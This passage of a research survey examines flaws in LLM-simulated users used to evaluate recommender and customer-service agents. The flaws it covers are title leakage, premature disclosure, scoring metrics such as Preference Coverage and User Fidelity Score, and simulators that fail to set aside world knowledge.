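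Leaks by the simulator are harder to deal with because they depend on how the conversation goes. A simulator has more chances to name the title in a long conversation, and conversations run long when the recommender fails at first. The dialogues without a leak therefore include a larger share of easy ones. A fairer comparison would rerun the same dialogues with a simulator that can't reveal the title.

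### Hiding the title but keeping the description

Zhu and colleagues built a simulator that comes close to this. SimpleUserSim is given the target's attributes, such as its genre and director, but receives the title only after the recommender has succeeded. It also has separate prompts for when the recommender is chatting, asking a question or making a recommendation, while iEvaLM uses a single prompt for all three.

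SimpleUserSim rarely named the target on ReDial. Excluding its leaks lowered Recall@50 by at most 0.3% for any of the four recommenders, compared with 7% to 18% for iEvaLM. The rerun also provides a rough check on the exclusion method. ChatGPT's Recall@10 on ReDial was 0.539 with iEvaLM, 0.387 after the researchers excluded iEvaLM's leaks, and 0.490 with SimpleUserSim, so exclusion had overstated the leaks' effect. For UniCRS, the corresponding scores were 0.454, 0.311 and 0.284, so exclusion had understated it. The two simulators also chat differently, so hiding the title may not account for the whole change.

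Some leakage remains even with this design. SimpleUserSim can't remove titles from the recorded openings, and leaving out the successes those titles caused cut ChatGPT's Recall@1 on OpenDialKG from 0.429 to 0.255. The simulator can also name the target even when its prompt contains no titles. If it says it likes a certain director and lists that director's best-known films, the target may be among them. Excluding such replies alone lowered the same score from 0.429 to 0.391.

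The same three researchers later developed CSHI, short for "Controllable, Scalable, and Human-Involved". According to *MedicalRec* (2026), it uses a plugin manager to control the simulator's behaviour at each stage of the conversation. CSHI gives the simulator the user's long-term preferences as well as the target's attributes, so the simulated user has some tastes that don't come from the target. *Towards Fast Domain Adaptation and Fine-Grained User Simulation* (2026) calls it a notable step beyond single prompts but finds its personas unstable and its behaviour too uniform. The target's attributes are still in the prompt, which is CSHI's main limitation with respect to leakage.

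### How much the attributes give away

Kim, Seo and colleagues (2024), in *Stop Playing the Guessing Game!*, tested how those attributes affect a score. They collected films that real users of the film site IMDb had liked and split each user's films at random into two groups. They gave the simulator the genres, directors, stars and plot summaries of the films in one group, but not the titles, and told it nothing about the films in the other. Films in both groups counted as targets. Conversations could last up to 20 turns.

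On the IMDb films that also appear in OpenDialKG, ChatGPT's average score was 0.86 for the films whose attributes the simulator had and 0.12 for the same users' other films. Results were similar for the set matched with ReDial. If a few attributes conveyed a person's taste, a recommender that understood the simulator should find films from both groups.

An uneven split could have caused such a gap, so Kim and colleagues compared the genres and plots of the two groups of films. The groups had a similarity score of 0.23, on a scale where two films of the same genre averaged about 0.31 and two of different genres about 0.17. Two random halves of the films a user had watched also scored 0.23, so the groups were as similar as a random split would be expected to make them.

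Kim and colleagues describe these conversations as a guessing game, in which the simulator keeps repeating the attributes of particular films while the recommender guesses. They conclude that such simulators substantially inflate scores. But part of the 0.74 gap may not be inflation, because the simulator had no information about the other films and so never asked for anything like them. Suppose a person likes both heist films and romances but asks only for a heist film. A recommender that suggests no romances would score low on them because the user didn't ask for any.

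Separating these explanations requires testing ChatGPT with a simulator that has no attributes from either group. Kim and colleagues built such a simulator as part of an evaluation method called PEPPER.

### A simulated user without a target

PEPPER starts with a real person's IMDb reviews. It divides the person's films into "seen" films, which inform the simulator, and highly rated target films, which it holds back for scoring. A language model turns the reviews of the seen films into lists of likes and dislikes, then into a short description of the person's general taste. The simulator opens a new conversation with a request based on this description instead of using a recorded opening, which could leak a title.

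At every turn, the simulator receives the recommender's top four films with their plots. If the list includes a film the person has seen and reviewed, the simulator looks up that review. For a film the person hasn't seen, it generates an opinion from the general description. It uses these opinions in its next message, so the user's stated preferences can develop during the conversation.

In one example, the description includes a liking for heist plots and "vibrant animation styles". ChatGPT recommends *Ocean's Eleven*, one of the held-back films, and the simulator responds well to the heist. But it also praises the film's vibrant animation style, and *Ocean's Eleven* is live action. The simulator has applied the user's general taste without checking whether it fits the film.

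Kim and colleagues tested the simulator's taste by asking it which of two held-back films suited it better. It chose the film that the real user had rated higher in 69.5% of pairs, compared with 50% expected from guessing. A simulator given raw reviews instead of the description did so in only 50.6%. The description helps, but the simulator still disagrees with the real user on almost a third of the pairs.

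The researchers also introduced a score called *Preference Coverage*. Recall@k treats each turn separately, so a recommender can earn the same credit repeatedly by showing the same film. Preference Coverage counts each target once:

Preference Coverage after turn *t* = (the user's targets that have appeared on any list up to turn *t*) ÷ (all of the user's targets)

The result is an average over users. Suppose a user has four targets. A recommender that shows the same target on three turns has a recall of 0.25 each time, and its coverage remains 0.25. If it shows a different target on the third turn, recall is still 0.25, but coverage rises to 0.50.

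The table shows ChatGPT's Preference Coverage under each kind of simulator, in each case for 100 users and lists of 50 items. "Described" items are those whose attributes the first simulator had. The second simulator had no attributes from either group. The last row comes from a repeat of the experiment with electronics sold on Amazon.

| Data | Simulator with attributes: described items | Simulator with attributes: other items | Target-free simulator: described items | Target-free simulator: other items |
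|---|---|---|---|---|
| Films, OpenDialKG | 0.883 | 0.205 | 0.215 | 0.218 |
| Films, ReDial | 0.880 | 0.067 | 0.125 | 0.132 |
| Amazon electronics | 0.147 | 0.009 | 0.095 | 0.071 |

For the OpenDialKG films, removing the attributes lowered the score on described films by 0.67 and raised the score on the others by only 0.01, so nearly all of the gap came from the clues about the described films. The results for the ReDial films were similar, although coverage of the other films doubled. For electronics, the score on described items fell by 0.05 and the score on the others rose by 0.06, so about half of the gap came from the simulator not mentioning the user's other tastes.

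The drop of 0.67 is best read as an upper limit on the inflation. A real person looking for a certain kind of film would reveal some of its attributes if the recommender asked, and a recommender deserves credit for asking. PEPPER's simulator can't give those answers because it has only general preferences. A third simulator that knew the attributes but revealed each one only when asked a suitable question would show how much of the 0.67 a recommender could recover by asking.

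The choice of simulator also affects how the recommenders rank. On ReDial's described films, UniCRS beat BARCOR by 0.372 to 0.210 when the simulator had attributes, but lost by 0.078 to 0.111 when the simulator didn't. With 100 users and scores this low, the second difference may be partly chance. KBRD scored only 0.050 on the described ReDial films, so it evidently couldn't use the clues. Its score is therefore no more trustworthy for having almost no gap between the two groups of films.

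### What to score when the user has no target

PEPPER withholds the target films from the simulator, but the scorer still needs them as an answer key. They are the held-back films that the real person rated highly. As with Recall@k, any other film counts as a miss, even if the simulator responds enthusiastically to it. The recommender also gets credit for a film in the key if the simulator rejects it.

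Another problem is that Preference Coverage rewards a recommender for showing many different films. A recommender can list 50 new films at each of 20 turns, or 1,000 in total. If the catalogue has 5,000 films, choosing those 1,000 at random would give an average coverage of 0.20. ChatGPT scored 0.10 on ReDial and 0.23 on OpenDialKG in the full experiment with 500 users, so a random recommender would be a useful baseline. The simulated user is also shown only the first four films on each list, while the score includes all 50, so a target in 30th place raises the score even though the user never sees it.

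Which recommender scores higher can depend on the metric. In the full experiment on ReDial, KBRD's average Recall@50 per turn was 0.035 and ChatGPT's was 0.014, but ChatGPT had the higher Preference Coverage, at 0.104 to KBRD's 0.048. ChatGPT changed its list from turn to turn, while KBRD mostly repeated the same recommendations. Kim and colleagues take the higher coverage as a sign that ChatGPT was exploring the user's preferences. This is plausible, but we can't tell from the score alone whether ChatGPT changed its list in response to the user.

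Titles can also enter the conversation through a person's viewing history. *Prompt Optimization for User Simulation in Conversational Recommender Systems* found that simulators given raw histories repeated titles from them in almost all of the replies examined. When short descriptions of taste replaced the histories, none of 100 replies repeated a title. The simulator's choice of films also became more varied. Its entropy, a measure of how unpredictable the choices are, rose from 6.42 to 9.27, compared with 10.07 for real users. However, the researchers had also tuned the simulator's prompt to demand variety, so the descriptions may not account for all of that increase.

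### Later designs that still depend on a target

Researchers still use targets in some form, even in designs meant to remove them. *Interplay* (Ramos, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes its method as "reference-free". It trains two separate models, one to play the user and one to recommend, and neither receives the target's title. The user model gets a summary of general tastes, three films with reviews, and a set of desired qualities taken from a review of the target film. It therefore depends on the target much as SimpleUserSim does, although the qualities come from a person's opinion and may identify the film less directly than a list of its cast would.

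The main difference between iEvaLM and *Interplay* is that the simulated user in *Interplay* may accept any film that fits, and the conversation ends when it does. In iEvaLM, the user has to refuse every film except the target. Ramos and colleagues point out that someone who wants a romantic comedy for the evening would usually be happy with several films.

Ramos and colleagues tested their user model by replaying about 2,000 existing dialogues and recording which suggestion it accepted. The model accepted the target in 93% to 95% of the dialogues and an earlier suggestion in 2% to 5%. Llama 3.1 70B, a much larger model without special training, accepted the target in 36%. The researchers conclude that their model can recognise a suitable film without being told the target's title.

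Other explanations also fit the result. The dialogues came from PEARL, a collection that GPT-3.5 wrote with the target already chosen, and the user model had trained on other PEARL dialogues. It may have learned how a PEARL recommender introduces the right film, or when PEARL users usually say yes. A user open to several films might also be expected to accept an earlier suggestion more often than one time in twenty. Replacing the target in these dialogues with another film that has the same qualities would help settle the question. If the simulator accepted the replacement about as often, it would be responding either to the film's qualities or to the dialogue's familiar pattern. Repeating the test with a film that has the wrong qualities could distinguish between the two.

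The recommender is hard to score without a fixed target. Its Recall@1 was 0.022, so its single suggestion matched the target about once in 46 attempts. This was about 15 times the score of an untrained model four times its size, but it provides little information about the quality of the other 45 suggestions. Ramos and colleagues therefore added a *Match Score*, which uses data on films and viewers to measure how similar the suggested film is to the target. Their recommender scored 0.933 and UniCRS scored 0.913, although UniCRS found the target only about half as often. They acknowledge that nobody has yet checked the Match Score against real people's preferences. The score is also still based on the assumption that a good suggestion resembles one particular film.

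Other researchers still openly tell the simulator which item is the target. *Re2A* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies shopping assistants that share a view of a room or shop with the customer. Its simulator receives the scene and the target object's attributes and identification number, but must keep the number private. If the assistant suggests another object in the scene, the simulator restates the requirement that the suggestion failed to meet.

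In one example, the target is a black metal shelving unit beside a desk. The simulated customer asks for storage near the desk but doesn't want light wood. When the assistant offers a light-wood shelf anyway, the customer asks whether there is "a darker storage piece near the desk". The assistant then suggests the black unit, and the customer accepts it.

A hidden target is easier to justify here than in a film test, since a shopper looking round a room may well want one particular object. But the scenes contain only about 20 objects on average, so each clue rules out a large share of them. The conversation can also last 20 turns, so an assistant that offered one object per turn would usually find the target without understanding any of the shopper's requests.

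Lin and colleagues' second measure, the *weak-match rate*, would expose this strategy. It is the share of recommendations that name a visible object other than the target. An assistant that recommended the objects in the room one by one would have a very high rate, while theirs had a rate of 7.4% on one of the two datasets. They note that the measure counts every other object as wrong, though a real customer might have been happy with one of them.

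The researchers also repeated the test with a different language model as the simulator. With GPT-5.2, their assistant found the target in 46.8% of conversations, compared with 38.6% for the strongest competitor. With Claude Opus 4.8, the figures were 47.8% and 41.2%, so the lead shrank from 8.2 points to 6.6. Both simulators were given the target and followed the same rules, so this comparison tests the choice of model. It does not show how the assistants would do with a customer who had no particular item in mind.

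## Simulated users who volunteer information too early

In customer-service tests, the simulator can reveal the customer's details and wishes too soon, even though it usually has no target item to give away.

One telecom task in τ²-bench has the simulator play John Smith, whose phone shows "No Service". In a sample conversation from Barres and colleagues, the simulator opens by describing only the fault. The agent says it must first find his account and asks for a phone number, a customer ID, or a full name and date of birth, and the simulator gives the phone number. *UserProxyBench* (Jain and Sandhu, 2026) quotes a different simulator playing John Smith, which opens with "I'm John Smith, by the way. My number is 555-123-2002." Everything in this message is true, and the agent needs it. But identifying the customer was the agent's job, and we can't tell from this conversation whether it would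 have asked.

The effect of volunteering information early depends on the agent. The simulator in *MultiVerse* withholds certain details until the agent asks for them. In the tasks designed to test whether agents ask, 29.5% of attempts ended without the agent asking the user for information it needed. A simulator that gave those details at the start would have hidden this weakness, but for an agent that always asks, it would only have shortened the conversation.

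### The errors that τ²-bench's authors found

Barres and colleagues checked their simulators by hand, using conversations in which GPT-4.1 played both the customer and the agent. Two annotators reviewed each conversation. They checked whether every user turn followed the simulator's general guidelines and the task's instruction, used any tools correctly, and continued the conversation naturally. They classed an error as critical if it made the task impossible to complete and as benign if the agent could still complete it.

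| Domain | Conversations | Critical errors | Benign errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 100 | 13 (13%) | 34 (34%) | 47 (47%) |
| Retail | 50 | 6 (12%) | 14 (28%) | 20 (40%) |
| Telecom | 50 | 3 (6%) | 5 (10%) | 8 (16%) |

The airline and retail domains come from the original τ-bench, while telecom is new. The drop in total errors from 40% to 16% is too large to be due to chance, but the difference between six critical errors and three could be. Critical errors lower the agent's score unfairly. In 13% of the airline conversations, even a perfect agent would have failed.

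In the airline and retail conversations, the simulator most often broke rules about the structure of the dialogue, for example by sending a message and calling a tool in the same turn. It also invented details, left out requirements or ended the conversation too soon. In all eight telecom errors, it ended the conversation too soon by signalling a transfer to a human before the agent had made one.

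The listed error types don't include early disclosure, although the guidelines included the instruction "Wait for the agent to ask for specific information before providing it". It is unclear from the published counts whether GPT-4.1 followed this rule well or the annotators counted some breaches as errors of dialogue structure.

### How the mock phone limits errors

Barres and colleagues attribute the lower telecom error rate to how the environment constrains the user. John Smith's phone is in airplane mode, and its SIM card is out of place. The simulator's instruction mentions neither fault. It contains his name, number and complaint, and tells him to consider the problem solved when the status bar shows a signal.

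When the agent asks about the connection, the simulator calls a tool that reads the phone's state, then reports that airplane mode is on and there are no signal bars. The agent tells the simulator to turn airplane mode off, but the phone still has no signal. When the agent asks about the SIM card, the simulator finds that the phone doesn't recognise it. Reinserting the card restores the connection. The scorer checks the phone's state, so the simulator can't produce a success just by saying that everything works.

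This arrangement leaves the simulator little need to invent facts, because it can look them up, though it does less to prevent early disclosure. The first tool result in this conversation already listed the SIM card as invalid, but the simulator mentioned only what the agent had asked about. If it had reported the whole result, the agent would have learned of both faults at once and skipped a step of the diagnosis.

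Giving the simulator tools also doesn't ensure that it uses them. Jain and Sandhu describe a conversation in which the simulator says it is turning off airplane mode but never calls the tool, so the phone stays in airplane mode. In another, it says a picture message was sent successfully, although the last check had failed. The *MultiVerse* simulator has a narrower role, mostly answering questions from a short list of facts, and human reviewers found no breach of its guidelines in 97 of 100 conversations.

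### Scoring the simulator separately from the agent

Jain and Sandhu built UserProxyBench to measure how often simulators break their written instructions, whether or not the agent succeeds. It uses 375 tasks from the τ-bench family: 114 in telecom, 50 in airline, 114 in retail and 97 in banking. Seven language models each played the customer, and GPT-5.5 was always the agent. Each simulator attempted each task once, which gives 2,625 conversations.

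Claude Opus 4.8 wrote a checklist for judging the simulators on each task. It received the customer's private instruction, the general guidelines, a list of the customer's tools and one sample conversation. The sample showed which situations might arise but didn't determine what counted as correct. Each criterion had to quote the passage it was based on, concern only the simulator, and be something that a conversation could clearly violate. GPT-5.6-Sol then reviewed the checklists for faults such as redundant or unachievable criteria. The final set has 2,141 criteria, an average of 5.7 per task.

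The criteria cover four types of failure:

- **Premature disclosure:** the simulator volunteers facts, anticipates the agent's diagnosis or recites its instruction.
- **Lack of grounding:** it invents facts or claims to have done something it hasn't.
- **Goal deviation:** it gives up, stops early or accepts an outcome that its instruction rules out.
- **Missed information:** it withholds something the agent asked for, or skips an action the agent requested.

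Claude Opus 4.8 graded the conversations one criterion at a time, without being told which model had played the customer. The result is the *User Fidelity Score*, or UFS. If conversation *i* has *m* applicable criteria, each worth 1 if the simulator meets it and 0 if not, then

*f*ᵢ = criterion 1 × criterion 2 × … × criterion *m*

UFS = (*f*₁ + *f*₂ + … + *f*ₙ) ÷ *N*

where *N* is the number of scored conversations. A single failure makes *f*ᵢ zero, so UFS is the share of conversations in which the simulator met every criterion. This is a strict standard. A simulator that met each of six criteria 95% of the time, independently, would have a UFS of only 0.95⁶, or about 0.74. The score also treats all failures alike, so giving a phone number one turn early costs as much as abandoning the task.

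Using the same model to write and grade the criteria is a weakness, because a misreading of an instruction could affect both steps. One author read ten tasks in full and checked another 50 criteria and judgements. These checks led to two changes in the procedure, but nobody has measured how closely independent human graders would agree with the model.

The telecom tasks allow a partial check without a language model because the answer key lists the changes the customer should make to the phone. Of the 658 conversations that could be checked this way, 54 lacked a required change, yet the simulator had passed every criterion in 23 of those 54. Counting these omissions would lower the simulators' telecom scores by 0.009 to 0.070 without changing their order. The check cannot detect early disclosure, because disclosure does not change the phone's state.

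### Equal rewards, unequal simulators

The table shows the agent's task reward and the simulator's UFS. The overall figures weight the four domains equally, and the cost is the simulator's average cost per conversation.

| Simulator | Reward, all domains | UFS, all domains | Reward, telecom | UFS, telecom | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.796 | 0.864 | 0.965 | 0.711 | $0.0558 |
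| Gemma-31B | 0.737 | 0.845 | 0.912 | 0.781 | $0.0175 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.784 | 0.778 | 0.947 | 0.474 | $0.1841 |
| Gemma-26B | 0.720 | 0.759 | 0.833 | 0.588 | $0.0147 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.720 | 0.752 | 0.947 | 0.737 | $0.0063 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 0.779 | 0.612 | 0.895 | 0.254 | $0.0249 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.644 | 0.599 | 0.895 | 0.325 | $0.0144 |

The agent's mean reward ranged from 0.644 to 0.796, although only the simulated customer changed. GPT-5.4-mini accounts for half of this spread, since the other six rewards lie between 0.720 and 0.796. With one run per task, the rewards for six equally good simulators could differ by about 0.05 by chance. The evidence that the choice of simulator affects the reward is stronger for the retail tasks, where rewards ranged from 0.588 to 0.886.

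The reward is a poor measure of whether the simulator followed its instructions. On the telecom tasks, the agent succeeded in 108 of 114 conversations with each of two simulators, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1-mini, for a reward of 0.947. But Claude Sonnet 4.6 met all its criteria in only 54 conversations (a UFS of 0.474), compared with 84 for GPT-4.1-mini (0.737).

Across all four domains, 24.4% of the successful conversations contained at least one simulator failure, and most of these conversations were in telecom. The published figures imply a rate of about 44% for successful telecom conversations and 13% for the other three domains combined. In telecom, the agent succeeded in about 89% of the conversations where the simulator failed at least one criterion and 93% of those where it met them all.

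These results seem to conflict with the hand-checked conversations, in which telecom had the most reliable simulator. Some of the difference must come from the choice of model. Barres and colleagues used GPT-4.1. In these results, the smaller GPT-4.1-mini failed in 26% of telecom conversations, while Qwen3.6-35B failed in 75%.

The grader may also have applied a stricter standard than a human annotator would. In the sample conversation, the agent asked John Smith for any one of three forms of identification, and the simulator gave both his phone number and his name. A human annotator would probably accept this, but a grader applying the rule literally could count the name as unrequested.

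### Why early disclosure barely changes the reward

Premature disclosure was the most common type of failure, with 480 cases, compared with 134 for goal deviation. To estimate the effect of each type, Jain and Sandhu compared the agent's pass rate in conversations with and without that failure, separately for each combination of simulator and domain. They included only combinations with at least five conversations in each group.

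Goal deviation reduced the pass rate by 0.515 on average, which is unsurprising because an agent can rarely complete a booking for a customer who gives up. Premature disclosure reduced it by only 0.043 on average. The median effect was an increase of 0.033, so the agent did better in at least half of the combinations when the simulator disclosed too much, but larger falls elsewhere made the average change negative. Some of these comparisons are very rough because one side has only five conversations, so a single result changes its pass rate by 20 percentage points. The figures are better evidence that the reward fails to detect early disclosure than that early disclosure has no effect on success.

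A likely explanation is that GPT-5.5 would have obtained most of the facts anyway. τ²-bench's retail policy, for example, tells the agent to identify every customer at the start, by email address or by name and postcode. A capable agent follows this instruction, so a customer who gives the details first saves it a question but doesn't turn a failure into a success. A weaker agent that often failed to ask might gain much more. Jain and Sandhu tested only one agent and list testing a second as future work.

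Early information has a larger effect in other tests. In AppWorld-UL, an assistant based on the same model nearly doubled its success rate when it had all of the user's hidden facts from the start. That assistant had no policy specifying which details were missing, so it normally had to notice the gap itself.

*LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) reports a similar pattern among 15 earlier models. On six kinds of generation task, the models performed 39% worse on average when they received instructions over several turns instead of all at once. They tended to guess at missing details, answer too soon and then rely on that answer. The timing of information therefore affects the score most when an agent is likely to act before asking questions.

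Simulated customers can also be easier than real ones in ways other than early disclosure. Xuhui Zhou and colleagues found that the agent generally succeeded more often with simulators than with people, but those simulators were also more cooperative and less likely to push back.

### Less work for the same reward

Early disclosure can change what an agent's score measures even when it doesn't change the score. An agent that always asks for identification earns the same reward either way, but when the simulated user volunteers it, the test can't distinguish that agent from one that opens an account as soon as it has a name.

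Jain and Sandhu compared successful conversations, all of which earned the agent the same reward. When the simulated user disclosed information early, the agent gathered less information, making 1.06 fewer tool calls and asking 0.26 fewer questions on average. The direction was the same for all seven simulators.

However, disclosure may not have caused the whole difference. Each simulator attempted each task only once, so the conversations with early disclosure involved different tasks from those without it. Suppose short tasks need five tool calls and long ones need nine, with or without early disclosure. If 60% of the conversations with early disclosure are short tasks, compared with 40% of the others, the averages are 6.6 and 7.4 calls, and the 0.8-call difference comes entirely from the mix of tasks.

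The researchers found that early disclosure was associated with a larger drop in tool calls than in questions, which is another reason for caution. A customer who gives a phone number early saves the agent a question, but the agent still has to call a tool to look up the account, so this kind of disclosure should mainly reduce questions. Other disclosures could explain the result. An order number, for instance, might let the agent go straight to the right record instead of searching a customer's whole history. But the tasks with early disclosure may also have needed fewer lookups to begin with.

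The existing data would allow a fairer comparison, because all seven simulators attempted the same tasks. Researchers could compare the agent's tool calls on tasks where one simulator disclosed too much and another did not. The simulators would still differ in other ways, but a controlled change avoids that problem. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Hengguang Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) moved requirements into the user's opening messages and replayed the same sessions with the same agents.

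Jain and Sandhu also compared simulators as a whole on the 374 tasks that all seven completed. The average number of turns the agent took had a correlation of 0.955 with the simulator's UFS and 0.594 with the agent's reward. This fits the idea that a simulator that follows its instructions makes the agent do more of the intended work, but correlations based on seven simulators are imprecise. The usual 95% intervals run from about 0.72 to 0.99 for UFS and from −0.29 to 0.93 for the reward.

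### What a more faithful simulator costs

Since the reward can't identify a good simulator, Jain and Sandhu suggest setting a minimum UFS and choosing the cheapest model that reaches it. Gemma-31B is the choice for a minimum of 0.84, at about 1.75 cents per conversation. Gemini 3.5 Flash is the choice for 0.86 and costs 3.2 times as much. GPT-4.1-mini is enough for 0.75, at well under a cent. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Qwen3.6-35B and GPT-5.4-mini are never the best choice under this rule, because another model is both cheaper and more faithful to its instructions than each of them.

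Small differences in price matter more in training than in a single evaluation. With 1,000 tasks and 64 conversations per task, Gemma-31B would cost about $1,100 for one pass through the tasks, compared with $3,600 for Gemini 3.5 Flash. These figures cover only the simulator and use prices from August 2026.

However, the rule treats each UFS as exact. With only one run per task, Gemini's overall lead of 0.019 over Gemma-31B could be due to chance. The ranking also varies by domain. On telecom tasks, Gemma-31B scored 0.781 and Gemini scored 0.711, so a company building a telecom agent would pay three times as much for Gemini even though it appears to follow its instructions less well on those tasks.

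Which simulator failures matter most also depends on what is being tested. When Jain and Sandhu left out the disclosure criteria, Qwen3.6-35B rose from sixth place to third and Gemma-26B fell from fourth to last. The simulators' disclosure scores had almost no correlation with their scores on everything else (0.071), so someone testing whether an agent asks the right questions should look at the disclosure score separately. In a test of whether an agent completes long tasks, a simulator that abandons its goal is a more serious problem than one that gives its name too soon.

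### Training agents with users who say too much

Developers also use simulated customers to train agents by reinforcement learning, which makes the agent's behaviour in highly rewarded conversations more likely. If the customer volunteers everything, the agent can earn the full reward without asking questions, so it gets little practice at asking them. It might even learn to act on the first message. Jain and Sandhu raised this concern but did not train any agents.

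In a related study, *Not Every User Says It All*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a small agent on τ²-bench's retail tasks with a simulated user who stated every detail clearly. When they then tested the agent with a user whose sentences each had a 40% chance of reaching it as "[inaudible]", its success rate fell from 53.9% to 41.2%.

The same model lost 14.7 points before any training, slightly more than the 12.7 it lost afterwards, so this result doesn't show that the talkative user made the agent worse at coping with missing information. Training with the partly inaudible user did not help either. An agent trained with that user succeeded in 39.2% of tasks when the user was partly inaudible and 47.1% when the user was clear.

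Prompting agents to ask more questions worked no better. On a second set of tasks, which involved bookings, it made them ask about five times as often after an inaudible sentence, but their success rate barely changed. A method in which the agent writes down what the task requires and what is missing before each action worked better. When a smaller model was then trained with the partly inaudible user, it succeeded on 76.8% of the booking tasks with that user, compared with 72.0% after standard training.

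Bao and colleagues' simulator responds as though it has already given the information, unlike one that waits to be asked. Their results are still a reason not to assume that an agent will learn to ask good questions simply because the simulated user it trains with provides less information.

Two other studies found benefits from training agents with more realistic simulated users. In *MIMESIS*, Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026) trained a simulator on human conversations and on 13 patterns of realistic behaviour, including holding back information and changing requirements partway through. An agent trained with this simulator across eight environments did better than one trained with GPT-5.5 as the user when both were tested with nine simulators that neither had trained with.

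*Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (Suh, Raj and colleagues, 2026) tested general chat assistants with 283 real people. An assistant trained with a language model that had only been told to play a user won 51% of comparisons with the untrained assistant, no better than chance. An assistant trained with a simulator that had learned from real users' messages won 58%.

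In both studies, the better simulator differed from the ordinary one in many ways, including tone, patience and consistency, so we can't tell from the results how much early disclosure contributed. Jain and Sandhu propose a small experiment comparing agents trained with simulators of high and low UFS. To isolate the effect of early disclosure, both simulators would need to use the same model and the same facts, with one told to wait for questions and the other told to state everything it knows at the start. Both agents would then need to be tested with customers who wait to be asked.

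## World knowledge the simulated user cannot set aside

Leaving a fact out of the prompt doesn't keep it from the simulated user if the model learned it in training. Telling the model to play a customer who has never heard of a product doesn't remove what it learned about that product.

### Telling a model to forget

Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?*, told three models to behave as if their knowledge ended in a particular year. The instruction worked about 82.5% of the time when a question asked directly about something that changed after that year, such as who is president of the United States, but about 19.2% of the time when a later event affected the answer indirectly.

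One of these indirect questions tells the model to answer as if its knowledge ended in 2018, then asks for the year of the Tokyo Olympics. Someone in 2018 would have said 2020, not knowing that a pandemic would delay the Games. A model that answers 2021 is relying on knowledge of the pandemic, even though it doesn't mention it.

Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, tested whether such failures come from gaps in the model's knowledge. They collected 900 historical events that the model could date correctly. They then gave it a knowledge cutoff at or before each event and asked whether the event had ever occurred. Llama 3.3 70B correctly answered "no" in only 72% of cases. This rose to 89.5% when it first wrote one sentence restating the cutoff and another recalling relevant facts from before that date. Even then, it failed on about one in ten events that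 it knew.

When Asai and colleagues told GPT-4o to think step by step, its success rate on the indirect questions fell from 50.5% to 25.1%. They suggest that the reasoning brought up later events. However, Gao and colleagues found that models trained to reason did much better on indirect questions, with DeepSeek-R1 succeeding on about 71% and the ordinary DeepSeek-V3 on about 14%. These findings don't necessarily conflict, since telling an ordinary model to think step by step is different from training it to reason.

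The percentages also depend on the choice of questions. With the same basic instruction and rule for success, GPT-4o changed its answer on 14% of the indirect questions in the first study and 57% in the second. The second study kept only questions that all its models could answer without a cutoff.

Asking a simulated user "Do you know this product?" is not a reliable check for world knowledge. Instructions to set that knowledge aside work best on direct questions like this one, and the reply comes from the same model whose knowledge is in doubt. The simulator can therefore answer "no" and still rate the product as though it had read about it. If the rating is a matter of opinion, there is no correct answer to compare it with.

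### Real items and invented twins

Lee and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing each real item with an invented one. They paired psyllium husk, for example, with "Psyllyer humb", which looks similar and seems to belong to the same category. A person who knows nothing about either should rate them about the same. If simulated people consistently rate the real item differently, something about it is affecting their answers.

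The experiment had five steps:

1. **Choosing real items.** The researchers chose obscure but verifiable items of six kinds: food supplements, skincare ingredients, food additives, household chemicals, brands and civic organisations. Each had a documented record that was clearly favourable or clearly unfavourable.
2. **Inventing twins.** A language model from outside the tested families and a program that generates nonsense words produced 1,158 candidate names.
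3. **Screening.** The researchers discarded 697 names because at least one of the tested models claimed to recognise them. They also dropped 14 real items that had no twin left. The final set had 88 favourable and 90 unfavourable items, each with one twin.
4. **Establishing ignorance.** The simulator played people with little knowledge of the subject. In one version of the test, the prompt stated that the person had never heard of the item. In another, the simulator first had to say whether it knew the item and then rate it. The last version reversed this order. In the two versions with a question, the researchers used only the ratings from trials where the answer was "no".
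5. **Collecting ratings.** Five commercial models, three from OpenAI and two from Google, gave 145,560 ratings on a seven-point scale. Some of these came from simulated experts or from models with no role to play, for comparison.

The table shows the average rating of the real items minus the average rating of their twins.

| How the test established ignorance | Favourable items | Unfavourable items |
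|---|---|---|
| The prompt stated that the person had never heard of the item | +0.324 | +0.077 |
| The simulator said "no" before rating | +0.391 | +0.093 |
| The simulator said "no" after rating | +0.467 | +0.096 |

Even with an explicit statement of ignorance, the favourable items scored 0.324 points higher than their twins (95% interval 0.243 to 0.407). The gap ranged from 0.188 to 0.407 across the five models, and 72 of the 88 items scored higher than their twins.

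The effect is modest compared with the gap among simulated experts, who were free to use what the model knew and rated favourable items at least 2.8 points above unfavourable ones. The statement of ignorance therefore suppressed most of the model's knowledge, but apparently not all of it.

In a separate check, the researchers told simulated people in the prompt that they had never heard of 24 of the real items, then asked whether they knew them. The researchers put 96 such questions to each of two models, and the simulated people never claimed to know an item. A designer who relied on this check would have concluded that the instruction worked perfectly.

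A general description of an uninformed person is even less reliable. Without the explicit statement, simulated people with little knowledge of the subject claimed to recognise 14.3% of the favourable real items but none of the twins.

### Separating familiarity from content

A real item could score higher than its twin because it seems familiar or because the model is using its stored knowledge of the item's merits. Lee and colleagues separated these explanations by using the favourable and unfavourable items together.

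Suppose familiarity changes every real item's rating by the same amount, *F*. Suppose also that the documented facts raise a favourable item's rating by *S* and lower an unfavourable item's rating by the same amount. If *d*_pos is the gap for favourable items and *d*_neg is the gap for unfavourable ones, then

*d*_pos = *F* + *S*

*d*_neg = *F* − *S*

Adding the two equations removes *S*, and subtracting the second from the first removes *F*:

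*F* = (*d*_pos + *d*_neg) ÷ 2

*S* = (*d*_pos − *d*_neg) ÷ 2

For household chemicals, the favourable items scored 0.285 above their twins and the unfavourable ones scored 0.565 below theirs. This gives

*F* = (0.285 − 0.565) ÷ 2 = −0.140

*S* = (0.285 + 0.565) ÷ 2 = +0.425

*S* is the larger component, so the ratings mostly followed the chemicals' real safety records, even though the prompt stated that the person had never heard of the chemicals.

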